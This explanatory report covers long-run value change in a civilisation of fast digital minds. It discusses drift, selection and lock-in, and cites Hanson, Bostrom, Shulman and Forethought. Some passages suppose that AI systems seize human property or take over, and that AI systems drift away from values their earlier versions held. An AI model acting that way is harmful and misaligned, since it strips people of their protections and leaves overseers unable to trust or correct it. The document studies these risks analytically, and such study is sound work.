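# Long-run change in a civilisation after superintelligence: value drift, selection and lock-in

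## The question and its terms

The study of long-run change after superintelligence is about what a civilisation would come to care about once digital minds do most of its thinking. Much of the difficulty comes from speed. If digital minds lived 1,000 times as fast as people do, their society would go through 5,000 years while a biological person aged five, and eleven months while that person slept for eight hours.

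Five thousand years is roughly the age of writing. Over that span people changed their views of slavery, kings and gods, and they did it with much the same brains throughout. Digital minds might lack even that anchor, since they could edit themselves and design their own successors. But they might also have the opposite power. A ruler who can copy a mind exactly, and keep the copy for ever, may be able to stop values from changing at all. So the woman at forty-five could find a society whose aims she no longer recognises, or one with exactly the aims it had when she turned forty. (Whether a society changes 1,000 times as fast because its members think 1,000 times as fast is a further question, since factories and experiments still run at the pace of physics.)

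### Fast minds and subjective years

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a society of them, that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work. It could outdo the best physicists, lawyers and generals at their own jobs, so a program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays.

An emulation is a working digital copy of a particular human brain. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how engineers might make one. They would freeze and slice the brain, scan the slices at high resolution, use software to map the neurons and the strength of their connections, and run a model of that map on a large computer. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares this to moving a program onto a new machine, which engineers can do without understanding how the program works. He argues that they could likewise copy a mind without understanding thought,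 provided they modelled the small parts of the brain well enough. If a firm scanned a contract lawyer this way, the copy could start work with her training, her memories and her opinions about right and wrong. An AI system designed from scratch would instead start with whatever values its makers managed to give it. "Posthuman population" covers all the minds that might succeed present humans: emulations, altered humans and designed AI systems.

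A subjective year is a year as a mind experiences it, and the speed-up factor is the number of subjective years the mind experiences per calendar year. At a factor of 1,000, a subjective year takes a little under nine hours. Running a mind faster does not make it more intelligent. An emulation of an ordinary lawyer at 1,000 times human speed has the same ability as the original, but she can spend nearly three subjective years on a brief due in a day.

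### Drift, selection and reflection

Suppose that when the woman is forty, nine in ten of the digital minds think it wrong to delete a copy of a mind without its consent, and that when she is forty-five, only one in ten think so. From the outside, she sees only that the share has fallen, which at least three different histories could explain.

The change might be value drift, meaning a change in what a mind or society ultimately cares about that is neither chosen nor the result of better reasons. Perhaps each generation of minds made a few exceptions to the rule, the next generation took the exceptions as normal, and after four thousand subjective years little of the rule remained, though nobody had decided on or argued for abandoning it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) lists some familiar human versions: people's goals shift when they go hungry, as they age, and when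 others press them to conform.

The change might instead come from selection, in which some heritable types become more common because they grow, survive or copy themselves more than others. No individual has to change her mind. The minds that deleted spare copies freely ran their businesses more cheaply, bought more computers and made more minds like themselves, until the scrupulous were a small minority. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control, are a slower, human example. Bostrom cites a 1953 figure of nine births per woman. Suppose that 1 per cent of a population has nine children per couple, that everyone else has two, and that every child grows up to live as its parents did. The large-family group makes up 4 per cent of the population after one generation, 17 per cent after two, 48 per cent after three and 81 per cent after four. In reality, some children leave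 and birth rates fall, which is why the Hutterites have not become a majority in North America. The calculation depends mostly on the assumption that children live as their parents did, and exact digital copying would come much closer to satisfying it than human families do.

The remaining possibility is reflection. The minds learned something, or heard an argument, and changed their view for reasons they themselves accept. For example, they may have found out that deletion does not harm a copy in the way they had feared. Most people want at least some change of this kind, because otherwise whatever they happen to believe now would be final.

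These causes call for different responses, so it matters whether anyone could tell them apart. Selection shows up in population counts, since some lineages have grown and others have shrunk. Drift and reflection are harder to separate, because both happen inside a mind as it takes in new experience. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest three signs of drift in an AI system. The first is that its present desires flatly contradict values that an earlier version stated clearly. The second is that an earlier version, given a short and faithful summary of what the system now wants, is confident that the system has broken a rule the earlier version never wanted broken. This test is practical with digital minds, since someone can restart the stored copy and ask. The third is that the system's conclusions depend on something that should not matter by its own standards, such as the order in which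 it met the arguments.

The test of order looks like the best of these because, unlike the test of the stored copy, it does not presume that the earlier view was right. For example, under the stored-copy test, a slave trader of 1750 given a fair summary of what his descendants think would have been quite sure that something had gone wrong with them. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that methods that suppress drift can also suppress the changes that come from learning and thinking. The order test does not settle everything either, because a mind could reach the same bad conclusion whatever the order.

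Historical changes mostly have a mixture of causes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of agriculture, which brought people together in larger groups, favoured hierarchical government and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. Some of that change will have come from selection, as hierarchical groups outgrew their neighbours. Some people will have gone along with what worked, and no doubt a few were persuaded.

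### How change might stop

*AGI and Lock-in* defines lock-in as an event after which some important feature of the long-run future is far less uncertain, because few alternatives remain likely. Human extinction is the plainest example. An earlier definition, in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, is based on ability rather than probability, and refers to key aspects of civilisation becoming almost impossible to change. This is hard to apply because it is unclear for whom change must be impossible. A government of AI systems might be able to amend its constitution at any time but never do so, because its designers gave it a strong dislike of amendments. It is unclear whether this is lock-in under Ord's definition, but it clearly is under the newer one.

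Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use "probability" to mean the forecast of an extremely well-informed observer who had watched millions of civilisations like ours, and who still treated things like the weather as random. They worry most about global value lock-in, after which every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller set than before and is very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

The philosopher William MacAskill accepts this definition as the best available but finds the word "lock-in" awkward. His example, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), is that either the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after superintelligence. The winner's system of government might change beyond recognition in later centuries, so nothing would have stayed fixed, but which country won could still affect how good the future is for as long as it lasts. He prefers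 "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily have gone otherwise, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how valuable the future is. The two ideas differ in degree, and "lock-in" is the more common term. It doesn't imply that the outcome is good or bad. A tyrant's decree and the considered judgement of a society that has deliberated for centuries can both count as lock-in, which *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges as a drawback of its definition.

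A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its own rule. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gives as examples a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart. A moral code could also qualify if everyone followed it and enforced it on everyone else. A singleton may contain enormous variety, as a liberal state does, but it cannot have a rival within reach. A government of the whole Earth would therefore not be a singleton if independent colonies on Mars could defy it.

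Technological maturity is the point at which a civilisation has invented nearly all the major technologies that are physically possible. It matters because inventions have often upset the values of the societies that made them, as the printing press did when it helped Protestantism spread, and a mature civilisation would have few major inventions left to make.

### Five claims about the long-run future

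Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman set out five views of what will happen to intelligent life over millions of years or more. The letters are theirs. The last two columns are added here and give the main force behind each view and its weakest point.

| Claim | Main force | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years. | Catastrophe | A civilisation that spreads out, or protects itself well enough to survive |
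| B. Life will spread through the stars and evolve quickly toward maximal reproduction. | Selection | A power that can restrain competition, or good values that compete just as well as any others |
| C. Moral thinking will reliably lead intelligent life to one particular higher goal. | Reflection | Careful thinkers who start from different places and stay apart |
| D. Nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose over the next thousand years. | Change without end | States of society that are easy to enter and very hard to leave |
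| E. A civilisation can stabilise many of its features for millions or trillions of years, in many different forms, so early events matter a great deal. | Deliberate fixing of values | AI systems whose goals cannot be kept steady, or a world in which no one has the power to fix anything |

Under A, B and C, the outcome is more or less settled already, whatever anyone does now. Under D, it stays open permanently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman defend E, under which the outcome is open today but could be settled fairly soon. They think D is unlikely and A, B and C are arguable.

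They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make very long stability technically feasible. They do not claim that anyone will choose it, and their argument does not require superintelligence. Feasible stability is also compatible with most of the other endings. If everyone could fix their values but nobody with enough power did so, selection would continue and the result might be B. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on whether someone both able and willing to hold values steady appears before competition determines it.

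History supports D, since human societies have never stopped changing. MacAskill replies in the Forethought essay that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball still ends up in a slot. *AGI and Lock-in* argues more precisely that a society with a fixed chance each year of falling into a stable state will end up in one if it lasts long enough. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 per subjective year, the cumulative chance is about 39 per cent over 5,000 subjective years and more than 99 per cent over 50,000. For minds at 1,000 times human speed, those periods are five and fifty calendar years.

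The figure of 1 in 10,000 is invented, and the argument assumes two things that a defender of D can reject: that a society can never leave a stable state, and that the yearly chance of entering one does not shrink over time. The chance might shrink if a society grew steadily better at avoiding lock-in. But rejecting the second assumption does not help D much, because a society permanently safe from every kind of lock-in would already have made one important feature of its future very stable. D is most plausible if nothing lasts, including the arrangements people make to keep the future open, and that is a strong claim about technologies that nobody has yet built.

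### Where the debate came from, and what it rests on

The modern argument starts with Hanson in 1994. He pointed out that Darwinian pressure on human values is slow because human generations are slow, and that cheap copying of minds could make it a powerful force again. In a mailing-list message, Hanson (2000) quoted with approval the roboticist Hans Moravec: "in the long run, survival requires change in directions not of your own choosing". Bostrom (2004) attacked what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution's good record so far gives grounds for trusting it in future. He argued that if evolution's default course were bad, only a singleton could correct it, and added in a note the following year that a singleton might last for ever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman then worked out in detail how such permanence could come about. Other writers cite their text as a work of 2022, but the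 Forethought edition is dated October 2023. In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values have an inherent disadvantage in competition, and MacAskill argued that events within present lifetimes could settle much of the long-run future. Hanson has since turned to a more immediate concern, and on his home page, *Robin D. Hanson*, he names cultural drift as the underlying cause of the worldwide fall in fertility.

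Claims about this subject rest far more on argument and models than on observation. Nobody has run a human brain on a computer, let alone observed a society of such brains for a thousand subjective years. The evidence we have comes from slow, mortal creatures who cannot copy themselves, and it bears on parts of the argument but does not test the whole.

Even the long record of progress is weaker evidence than it seems. Bostrom imagines that life dies out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arises. Any observers would still live on a planet where life survived and look back on an unbroken run of success, so that run cannot show that success was likely. Bostrom argues that people have no good reason to be confident that evolution will go well, though he does not claim that it will go wrong.

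The estimates in this literature are considered judgements rather than measurements. MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. Both have thought about the question for a long time, but other people who have thought about it just as long would give different estimates.

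## How thousands of years of change could fit into a few calendar years

The speed-up factor of 1,000 is Hanson's guess at the speed most emulations would find worth paying for. He thinks emulations could physically run anywhere from a million times slower than people to a million times faster. Their values need not change faster by the same factor, because much of what changed human values in the past would not speed up along with thought.

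### Why a digital mind could run fast

Brains are slow because nerve cells are slow. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, whereas glass fibre carries them at about 200 million. A nerve signal needs about a thousandth of a second to cross ten centimetres of brain. In a computer running the same brain 1,000 times as fast, the equivalent signal would have to arrive within a millionth of a second. A signal in glass fibre travels 200 metres in that time, so the computer could fill a large building. At a million times human speed, the signal would have time to travel only 20 centimetres, so the computer would have to be roughly as small as a head.

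The brain makes up for its slow parts by using tens of billions of them at once. This helps anyone who wants to speed up a copy, since engineers could divide the model among many chips and give each chip a small patch of neurons to simulate. To double the speed, they would halve the patches and buy twice as many chips. (This stops working once the chips spend most of their time passing messages to each other.)

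Running an emulation twice as fast costs about twice as much, and Hanson assumes this holds over the whole range of speeds he considers. An emulated lawyer at 1,000 times human speed costs 1,000 times as much per calendar hour as one at human speed, but also completes 1,000 times as many briefs. The price per brief is the same and the client gets it sooner, so on cost alone employers would keep choosing faster emulations.

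Two other features of Hanson's scenario make a speed of around 1,000 times human a reasonable place to stop. The first is that careers would be short in calendar time. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he puts an emulation's useful working life at perhaps a subjective century. At 1,000 times human speed that takes 37 days, so a worker can retire before her trade has changed much. At 100 times it would take a calendar year, and she would have to keep retraining. The second is that minds on opposite sides of a 30-kilometre city could still converse easily. At 1,000 times human speed, the wait for a reply would seem to last about a fifth of a second, which is tolerable, but at 10,000 times it would seem to last two seconds. Both figures are rough, and a factor of 500 or 3,000 would do about as well as 1,000.

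### Monthly doublings and a two-year era

Hanson gets his growth rate from history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years once they had industry. Growth sped up by a factor of 250 with farming and by about 67 with industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, and Hanson settles on a month or so, perhaps less. Each earlier era also saw seven to ten doublings. Ten doublings of a month or two would take ten to twenty months, which fits his estimate that the era of emulations might last only a year or two. He does not claim to know what would follow it.

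Two earlier jumps are little basis for predicting a third, and Hanson concedes that nobody understands the pattern well. His other reason to expect fast growth is that owners can copy emulations, so the workforce could grow as fast as factories made computers to run it.

An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, but emulations would experience this growth as slow. At 1,000 times human speed, a month lasts 83 subjective years, so their economy would grow by less than 1 per cent per subjective year, compared with nearly 5 per cent a year for an economy that doubles every 15 years. Hanson expects them to find their world more stable than people find theirs today. They could experience a thousand years without their society changing as much as we would expect ours to in that time.

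Some emulations would experience almost none of the era. Hanson expects old minds to lose their flexibility and then either end or retire to a much slower speed, at which they are cheap to keep running. How slow they would go depends on the price of memory. Katja Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that halving a mind's speed halves its computing bill but doesn't reduce the storage its memories need. Slowing down further therefore saves very little once storage is the larger part of the bill. Hanson used estimates of the brain's memory and computing power, along with hardware prices at the time, to calculate that the slowest emulations would run at between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth.

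For a retiree running at a millionth of human speed, a two-year era lasts about a minute. At the middle estimate, it lasts about six thousandths of a second, and a thousand calendar years last three seconds. Retirees at these speeds would have no chance to object to anything. Someone who retired in the first month would almost immediately find herself in whatever world came after the emulations, if that world had kept her running.

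### A thousand years in a month, or a century in a decade

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a far larger figure than Hanson's in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, his 2023 interview with Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. Patel describes one of the interview's topics as AI making "thousands of years of intellectual progress in a month", and he asks Shulman how to prepare for a thousand years of intellectual progress in a week. Shulman does not dispute the premise, but he answers that it would be better to spread the transition over a few years than to rush through it in a few months.

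A single line of thought would have to run 12,000 times faster than a human's to fit a thousand years of progress into a month. Many minds working in parallel could do it with a smaller speed-up. Suppose that progress is proportional to *s* × *N*^λ, where *s* is the speed-up factor, *N* is the number of minds relative to today's researchers, and λ is 1 if extra researchers never duplicate each other's work and lower if they do. With 100 times as many minds, the required speed-up factor is 120 if λ is 1 and 1,200 if λ is 0.5. These values of λ are illustrative, and the formula ignores the tendency of discoveries to get harder as the easy ones run out.

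A thousand years of progress in a month would be an extreme outcome even on Shulman's own picture. In the first half of the interview, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he estimates that the hardware for a training run costing hundreds of billions of dollars could run tens or hundreds of millions of human-scale minds. A hundred million minds at human speed do about 8 million years of thinking in a month. The world's roughly ten million human researchers would do 10 billion years of thinking in a thousand years, or 1,200 times as much. Running the minds faster does not close the gap, because the same hardware could then run fewer of them. More chips would help, and so would minds that are better at research than people are. Shulman expects both, and treats his head counts as a lower bound.

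When many minds think in parallel, their values change less than the total years of thinking suggest. If a hundred million minds do 8 million years of research in a month, each of them has still lived for only one month. They may have learned a great deal that changes their views, but none of them has had a thousand years in which their values could drift, and no generation has grown up and replaced its elders.

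In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the research organisation Forethought makes the more modest claim that AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. It estimates that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the effective number of AI systems that developers can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold, because the cost of running them falls tenfold and the stock of chips grows two and a half times. Once AI systems together do as much research as people do, total research effort will therefore start to grow very quickly.

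Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers get in each other's way and the remaining problems get harder. Allowing for both, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that research effort would have to grow 600-fold over a decade to yield a century of progress. In the essay's conservative scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold over the decade and yields a little over three hundred years of progress. That is about 17,000 times as much effort for about three times as much progress. The claim that AI could produce a century of progress in a decade is therefore fairly robust, because it would hold even if AI fell far short of the conservative scenario. For the same reason, a thousand years of progress in a month looks very hard to reach by adding researchers.

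The conservative scenario assumes that AI does not set off a self-sustaining acceleration in its own development, and the newest evidence suggests that it has not yet done so. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Progress would accelerate with no extra staff or chips if a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raised the pace of further improvement by more than 1 per cent. They calculate that this would require each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent since coding agents came into use. They call this a back-of-the-envelope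 figure, and because it has been rising, they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that AI progress can be rapid without being self-sustaining, and can become self-sustaining before the pace visibly picks up.

### What would stay slow

Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a faster mind waits longer, by its own reckoning, for every reply.

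| Message | Calendar delay | As felt at 1,000 times human speed | As felt at 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply from across a 30 km city | 0.0002 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Signal once round the Earth | 0.13 seconds | 2 minutes | 1.5 days |
| Reply from the Moon | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes | 30 days |
| Reply from Alpha Centauri | 8.7 years | 8,700 years | 8.7 million years |

For minds running at 1,000 times human speed, the delay on a call between continents would make it feel more like an exchange of text messages. This is one reason to expect fast minds to live close together, and Hanson expects most of them to live in a few dense cities. If some settled around another star, the wait for a reply from them would feel longer than the time people have had writing.

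Experiments would also be slow from the emulations' point of view. A drug trial that follows patients for three years would last 3,000 subjective years for the emulations waiting on the result. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that trials, laboratory equipment and the need to do some experiments one after another would hold AI researchers back, and it raises its estimate of the effort needed tenfold to allow for this. But it argues that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if particle physics did not advance at all. It adds that researchers could put the equivalent of millions of years of thought into designing a single experiment. That seems right about technology as a whole, but it is less helpful for forecasting values, which may depend more on the fields that experiments hold back. The contraceptive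 pill, for example, probably changed attitudes in the twentieth century more than most of that century's mathematics did.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman expects software to improve before robots multiply, because a better program can run at once on every existing chip, whereas a new chip design takes months to reach production. The car industry makes over 60 million vehicles a year, and he says the same mass of machinery would come to about a billion human-sized robots. He thinks the stock of robots could double in less than a year at first and then within months. A factory normally earns back its cost over about ten years, but an industry that doubles every year needs most of the return in the first year, which makes the factory about ten times as expensive for each robot it makes. Shulman thinks that mass production, better designs and the disappearance of most wages would make up the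 difference. Nobody can check that judgement about costs yet, but much faster growth is physically possible, since some cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in a day.

To a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, even a six-month doubling would seem to take 500 years. Such growth also could not last long. Shulman estimates that humanity uses less than a thousandth of the energy Earth could handle without overheating, which leaves room for about ten doublings, or somewhat more. Ten doublings would take five years at six months each, and less than one year at Hanson's pace.

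Biological people would still think and act at their current speed. If a person took five seconds to answer a question, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience the wait as 83 minutes. It would experience a government's four-year term as 4,000 years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates a much milder, tenfold acceleration by imagining that the past century's inventions had arrived on schedule but everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, thought he and his colleagues would have chosen a riskier course if they'd had to decide within 24 hours.

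### Which clock governs values

How much values would change in two calendar years depends on what drives the change. The rows below draw on different scenarios, so they give a range of possibilities.

| What might set the pace | Amount in two calendar years |
|---|---|
| Experience of minds at 1,000 times human speed | 2,000 subjective years |
| Generations, if each works for a subjective century | 20 generations |
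| Technology, at a century per decade | 20 years' worth of inventions |
| Physical growth, doubling every one to six months | 4 to 24 doublings, equal to 60 to 360 years of growth at the industrial pace |
| Experience of biological humans | 2 years |

History gives some support to the idea that technology and growth set the pace of change. Farming lasted about 10,000 years and industry has lasted a few hundred, yet Hanson finds changes of comparable importance in both. He thinks new attitudes come less from moral progress than from people adapting to new circumstances. Farmers needed discipline, obedience and marriage more than foragers did, and the wealth from industry let people give up some of these. On this view, emulations whose circumstances barely changed for a thousand subjective years would have little reason to change their values.

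But people have also changed their values a great deal while the economy stood almost still. Christianity went from a small Jewish sect to the official religion of the Roman Empire in about 350 years, without any technology comparable to the steam engine. At 1,000 times human speed, 350 years would take a little over four months. Shulman points out that fashion can keep changing forever without new inventions, because people take up a style while it is rare and drop it once it is common. Deep moral commitments may not change the way fashions do, but some of them also spread by imitation.

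Much social change comes from the young replacing the old, and digital minds could end that. They need not age or die, and an employer could keep restarting the same experienced worker from a stored copy instead of training a new one. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that if people became immortal and technology reached maturity, values might stabilise without much effort to preserve them. This would also require that AI systems could be given any goal reliably and cheaply, and that no goal made them more competitive than another.

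These sources of change would also last for different lengths of time. Shulman expects the burst of invention to end, since technology cannot keep doubling in power every few weeks for long before it reaches physical limits. So technology probably sets the pace during the first few calendar years, when there is most to invent. The minds would still exist after that, but any further change would have to come from experience, imitation or new minds, which might be slower but have no obvious end.

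### Why fast change would push people toward stability

When a society runs much faster than biological people do, dangers that are rare in its subjective time become frequent in theirs. Shulman asks his listeners to imagine that wars, or seizures of human property by AI systems, happen about once every thousand subjective years, which is peaceful by human standards. If the society runs at 1,000 times human speed, biological people would face about one a year. At a million times, they would face one about every nine hours.

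Suppose a woman of forty hopes to live to eighty-five. If such disasters strike at random, once per thousand subjective years on average, she has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through the first calendar year without one, and less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through five. For her to have a 90 per cent chance of reaching eighty-five without one, the risk would have to be no more than about 1 in 430,000 per subjective year. No human institution has come close to such a record. Hanson expects most people to live off investments in the emulations' economy, so she would be relying on fast minds to honour her claims for 45,000 of their years, roughly as long as modern humans have lived in Europe.

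So she has a strong interest in rules that hardly ever fail, even if she does not care about posterity. Shulman thinks this might help, because people who neglect dangers fifty or a hundred years off might work quite hard to prevent a war they expect this year. He suggests that a permanent treaty against wars of mass destruction would become much more attractive. The rules would have to be very strict. For example, if one election in fifty produced a dictator who programmed the police to keep him in power for ever, a society with four-year terms would expect to lose its democracy within 200 subjective years, or 73 calendar days.

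The argument assumes that disasters speed up as much as experience does, which is doubtful for those that require physical force. Armies have to build weapons, and if factories double only every six months, a thousand subjective years may pass without anyone becoming much better armed. Taking property by hacking or by changing the law would not have to wait for factories. People therefore have more reason to fear losing their property in a fast society than to fear a thousand years' worth of wars.

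People who want stability may also lack the power to impose it. In Hanson's scenario, humans are a slow minority who own a good deal and do little of the work. He thinks they might still be safe, because the strong would use the same laws to keep the peace among themselves and could not easily deny the weak their protection. Retired emulations would be natural allies, since they would be just as easy to rob, and any worker who hoped to retire would have a reason to protect them. But a worker with a subjective century of employment ahead of her might rarely think about retirement, and most of Hanson's emulations exist for only a few hours before they end or retire.

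People could also ask for a limit on how fast minds run. At ten times human speed, the woman's remaining 45 years would contain 450 subjective years, and the tolerable risk would rise from 1 in 430,000 to about 1 in 4,300 per subjective year, which is still demanding. But somebody would have to enforce the limit on every computer capable of running a mind, for as long as anyone could gain by breaking it.

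## How values drift without anyone choosing it

Slower minds and stricter rules would not, by themselves, stop the minds' values from changing. The woman of forty might get both and still find at eighty-five that the minds who keep the treaty no longer care about the people it protects. This could happen without anyone planning it or arguing for it, because minds pick up new aims as they learn and their successors resemble them imperfectly. Over thousands of subjective years, these small differences might cancel out or build up, or something might pull the values back. Much of the disagreement about drift is about which of these would happen.

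### Where the small changes come from

An emulated lawyer might start her career wanting her clients to get a fair hearing. Winning cases usually serves that aim, and her employer rewards her for it. After thirty subjective years she may care about winning for its own sake, even when the other side deserves the hearing. AI researchers call this change, in which a means becomes an end, intrinsification. It is hard for the mind undergoing it to notice, because the old and new goals lead to the same action on most days.

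An exact copy of the lawyer would start with exactly her values. But a developer who wants a better mind has to train a new one, and training passes values on only approximately. Suppose each commitment has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing from one generation to the next, and nobody restores those that are lost. After 20 generations, 98 per cent of the original commitments survive, but after 2,000 only 14 per cent do. Minds running at 1,000 times human speed would go through 20 generations in two calendar years if each generation lasted a subjective century, and 2,000 if each lasted a subjective year. How often developers replace minds may therefore matter as much as how fast the minds run.

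Children also learn their parents' values from incomplete evidence. A boy whose grandparents lived through a famine may learn to finish everything on his plate. He has never been that hungry, so to him the rule is a matter of manners, and his own children may see no reason to keep it. Hanson argues in *Abstraction Worsens Drift* that abstract goals are harder to copy reliably than specific ones. Parents can easily tell whether a child has learned to fast on Fridays, but "respect human dignity" could mean something different to each generation without anyone noticing. Societies whose circumstances change quickly still have reason to prefer abstract goals, because specific rules go out of date.

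Adults also copy each other, especially people of high status, and they copy bad habits along with good ones. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a series of debates about AI in which Hanson says that arguments seldom change values and that people mostly go along with the world around them. If he is right, being good at reasoning protects a society from drift less than one might hope.

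Values can also drift through AI advisers. These advisers learn what people want from what people write, and each new version learns from people who have already taken the previous version's advice. If an adviser slightly overstates how much people care about convenience, its users may come to care about it more, and what they write will then match the overstatement when the next version learns from it.

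### How far small changes add up

In the simplest model of drift, a society's values take a random walk along a single scale, say from complete deference to authority to complete independence. Each year they move one step up or down with equal chance. Steps in opposite directions partly cancel. Because each step is independent of the earlier ones, the average squared distance from the start grows by one each year, so the typical distance grows with the square root of the time. After 1,000 subjective years, it is about 32 steps.

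Values that drift as a random walk move away from their starting point more slowly than people tend to expect. Over 5,000 years, a society drifts only about seven times as far as it does in one century. But values have many dimensions, which makes a society much less likely to wander back to where it began. A random walk along a line always returns to its starting point eventually, but on a three-dimensional grid it has about a 34 per cent chance of ever returning, and in a hundred dimensions about half of 1 per cent.

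The model assumes that every direction is equally likely and that nothing holds the society back. If either assumption fails, the result changes a great deal. Suppose a pull back towards the start removes a fraction *k* of the distance *x* each year, so that next year's value is (1 − *k*)*x* plus a random step. The typical distance then levels off at 1/√(2*k* − *k*²) steps. With a pull of 1 per cent a year, that is about seven steps, however long the society lasts. A steady push in one direction has the opposite effect, because its yearly contributions don't cancel and the distance it adds grows in proportion to time.

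| Subjective years | Random walk: typical distance in steps | Random walk with a 1 per cent pull back each year | Distance from a steady push of one-twentieth of a step a year, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 7.1 | 50 |
| 5,000 | 71 | 7.1 | 250 |

A steady push of one-twentieth of a step per year would be almost invisible even over a century, but after 400 years its effect overtakes that of the random steps. People worried about very long spans therefore have more reason to look for small, persistent biases in learning and copying than for dramatic swings.

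Writers disagree about whether anything pulls human values back when they drift. In the debates that Lantz paraphrases, Katja Grace suggests that people's means have changed a lot while core values, such as wanting to experience happiness, have changed little. Hanson replies that ancient people cared much less about happiness than people do now, and that anthropology shows how malleable human values are. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation with the values of China in 2000 BC, because humans have adapted to their circumstances in a fairly consistent way. Hanson's examples show that values can vary widely, but not that nothing pulls them back, since in every known society most people have still wanted food, company and the good opinion of their neighbours.

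An emulation would inherit whatever pull on its values comes from the structure of the brain, at least until somebody edited it. An AI system designed from scratch would have such a pull only if its makers supplied one, for instance by regularly comparing the system with a stored copy.

### Few lineages, fast takeovers

Biologists use a model called neutral drift to work out how one variant replaces another in a population when neither has an advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* points out that natural selection can work on anything in which later members resemble earlier ones, whether parents pass on genes or teach skills. The same is true of neutral drift, so the model can apply to values.

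In a hypothetical civilisation with 300 lineages of digital minds, every lineage in each generation takes its view about deleting copies from a randomly chosen lineage of the previous generation. The share of lineages holding each view rises and falls by chance until all 300 hold the same one. Because no view has an advantage, the expected share of each stays constant. If 10 per cent of the lineages start out in favour of free deletion, the expected final share is also 10 per cent. Since the final share can only be zero or 100 per cent, free deletion has a 10 per cent chance of taking over completely.

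This takes longer in larger populations. From an even split, it takes an average of about 1.4 generations per lineage, or about 416 generations for 300 lineages. If each generation works for a subjective century at 1,000 times human speed, that is 42 calendar years, and the woman of forty would be eighty-two. If developers instead retrain every subjective decade, it takes about four calendar years. Ten billion minds that copied each other at random would need about 14 billion generations.

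How fast values drift depends on the number of independent sources they come from. If an employer ran a billion emulations but restarted them all from 300 stored originals, their values would drift as though the population had 300 members. Likewise, if eight billion people all took their opinions from the same fifty celebrities, their opinions would drift as fast as those of a village.

Over an unlimited future, new values replace old ones at the same average rate in a large population as in a small one. A population of ten billion has ten billion members in which new variants can arise, but each variant has only a one in ten billion chance of taking over. The first complete takeover would be billions of generations away, however, so over a few thousand generations a large population with many independent members is much safer from drift.

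Separate cultures offer a similar protection. If 400 cultures each drift for 1,000 years, each typically ends up about 32 steps from where it started. Because they drift in different directions, their average moves by only 1.6 steps. Some will still be close to where they started, and later generations could learn from them. If the world had a single culture, the same drift would typically move everyone about 32 steps.

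### Hanson's worry about a single world culture

Hanson thinks this is already happening to humanity. In *Our Big Oops* he compares a culture to a species, since the members of each share its defining features. Such features improve fastest when there are many small groups, so that better versions can replace worse ones. But over the last few centuries, he argues, hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and these to a single elite culture that spans the world. Cultures now hardly ever die, because of health, wealth and peace. Fast economic growth keeps changing what a culture needs to do well, and people most admire activists who push for large changes that have little to do with whether the culture can last. In the random-walk model, these changes correspond to larger steps, a weaker pull and a number of walkers falling towards one.

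Hanson uses "drift" more broadly than this report has so far. He means cultural change that selection does not guide, which includes changes that people argued for and chose. The abolition of slavery could count as drift in his sense even if everyone who supported it had excellent reasons. So someone can accept his account of the past two centuries and still think that much of the change came from reflection.

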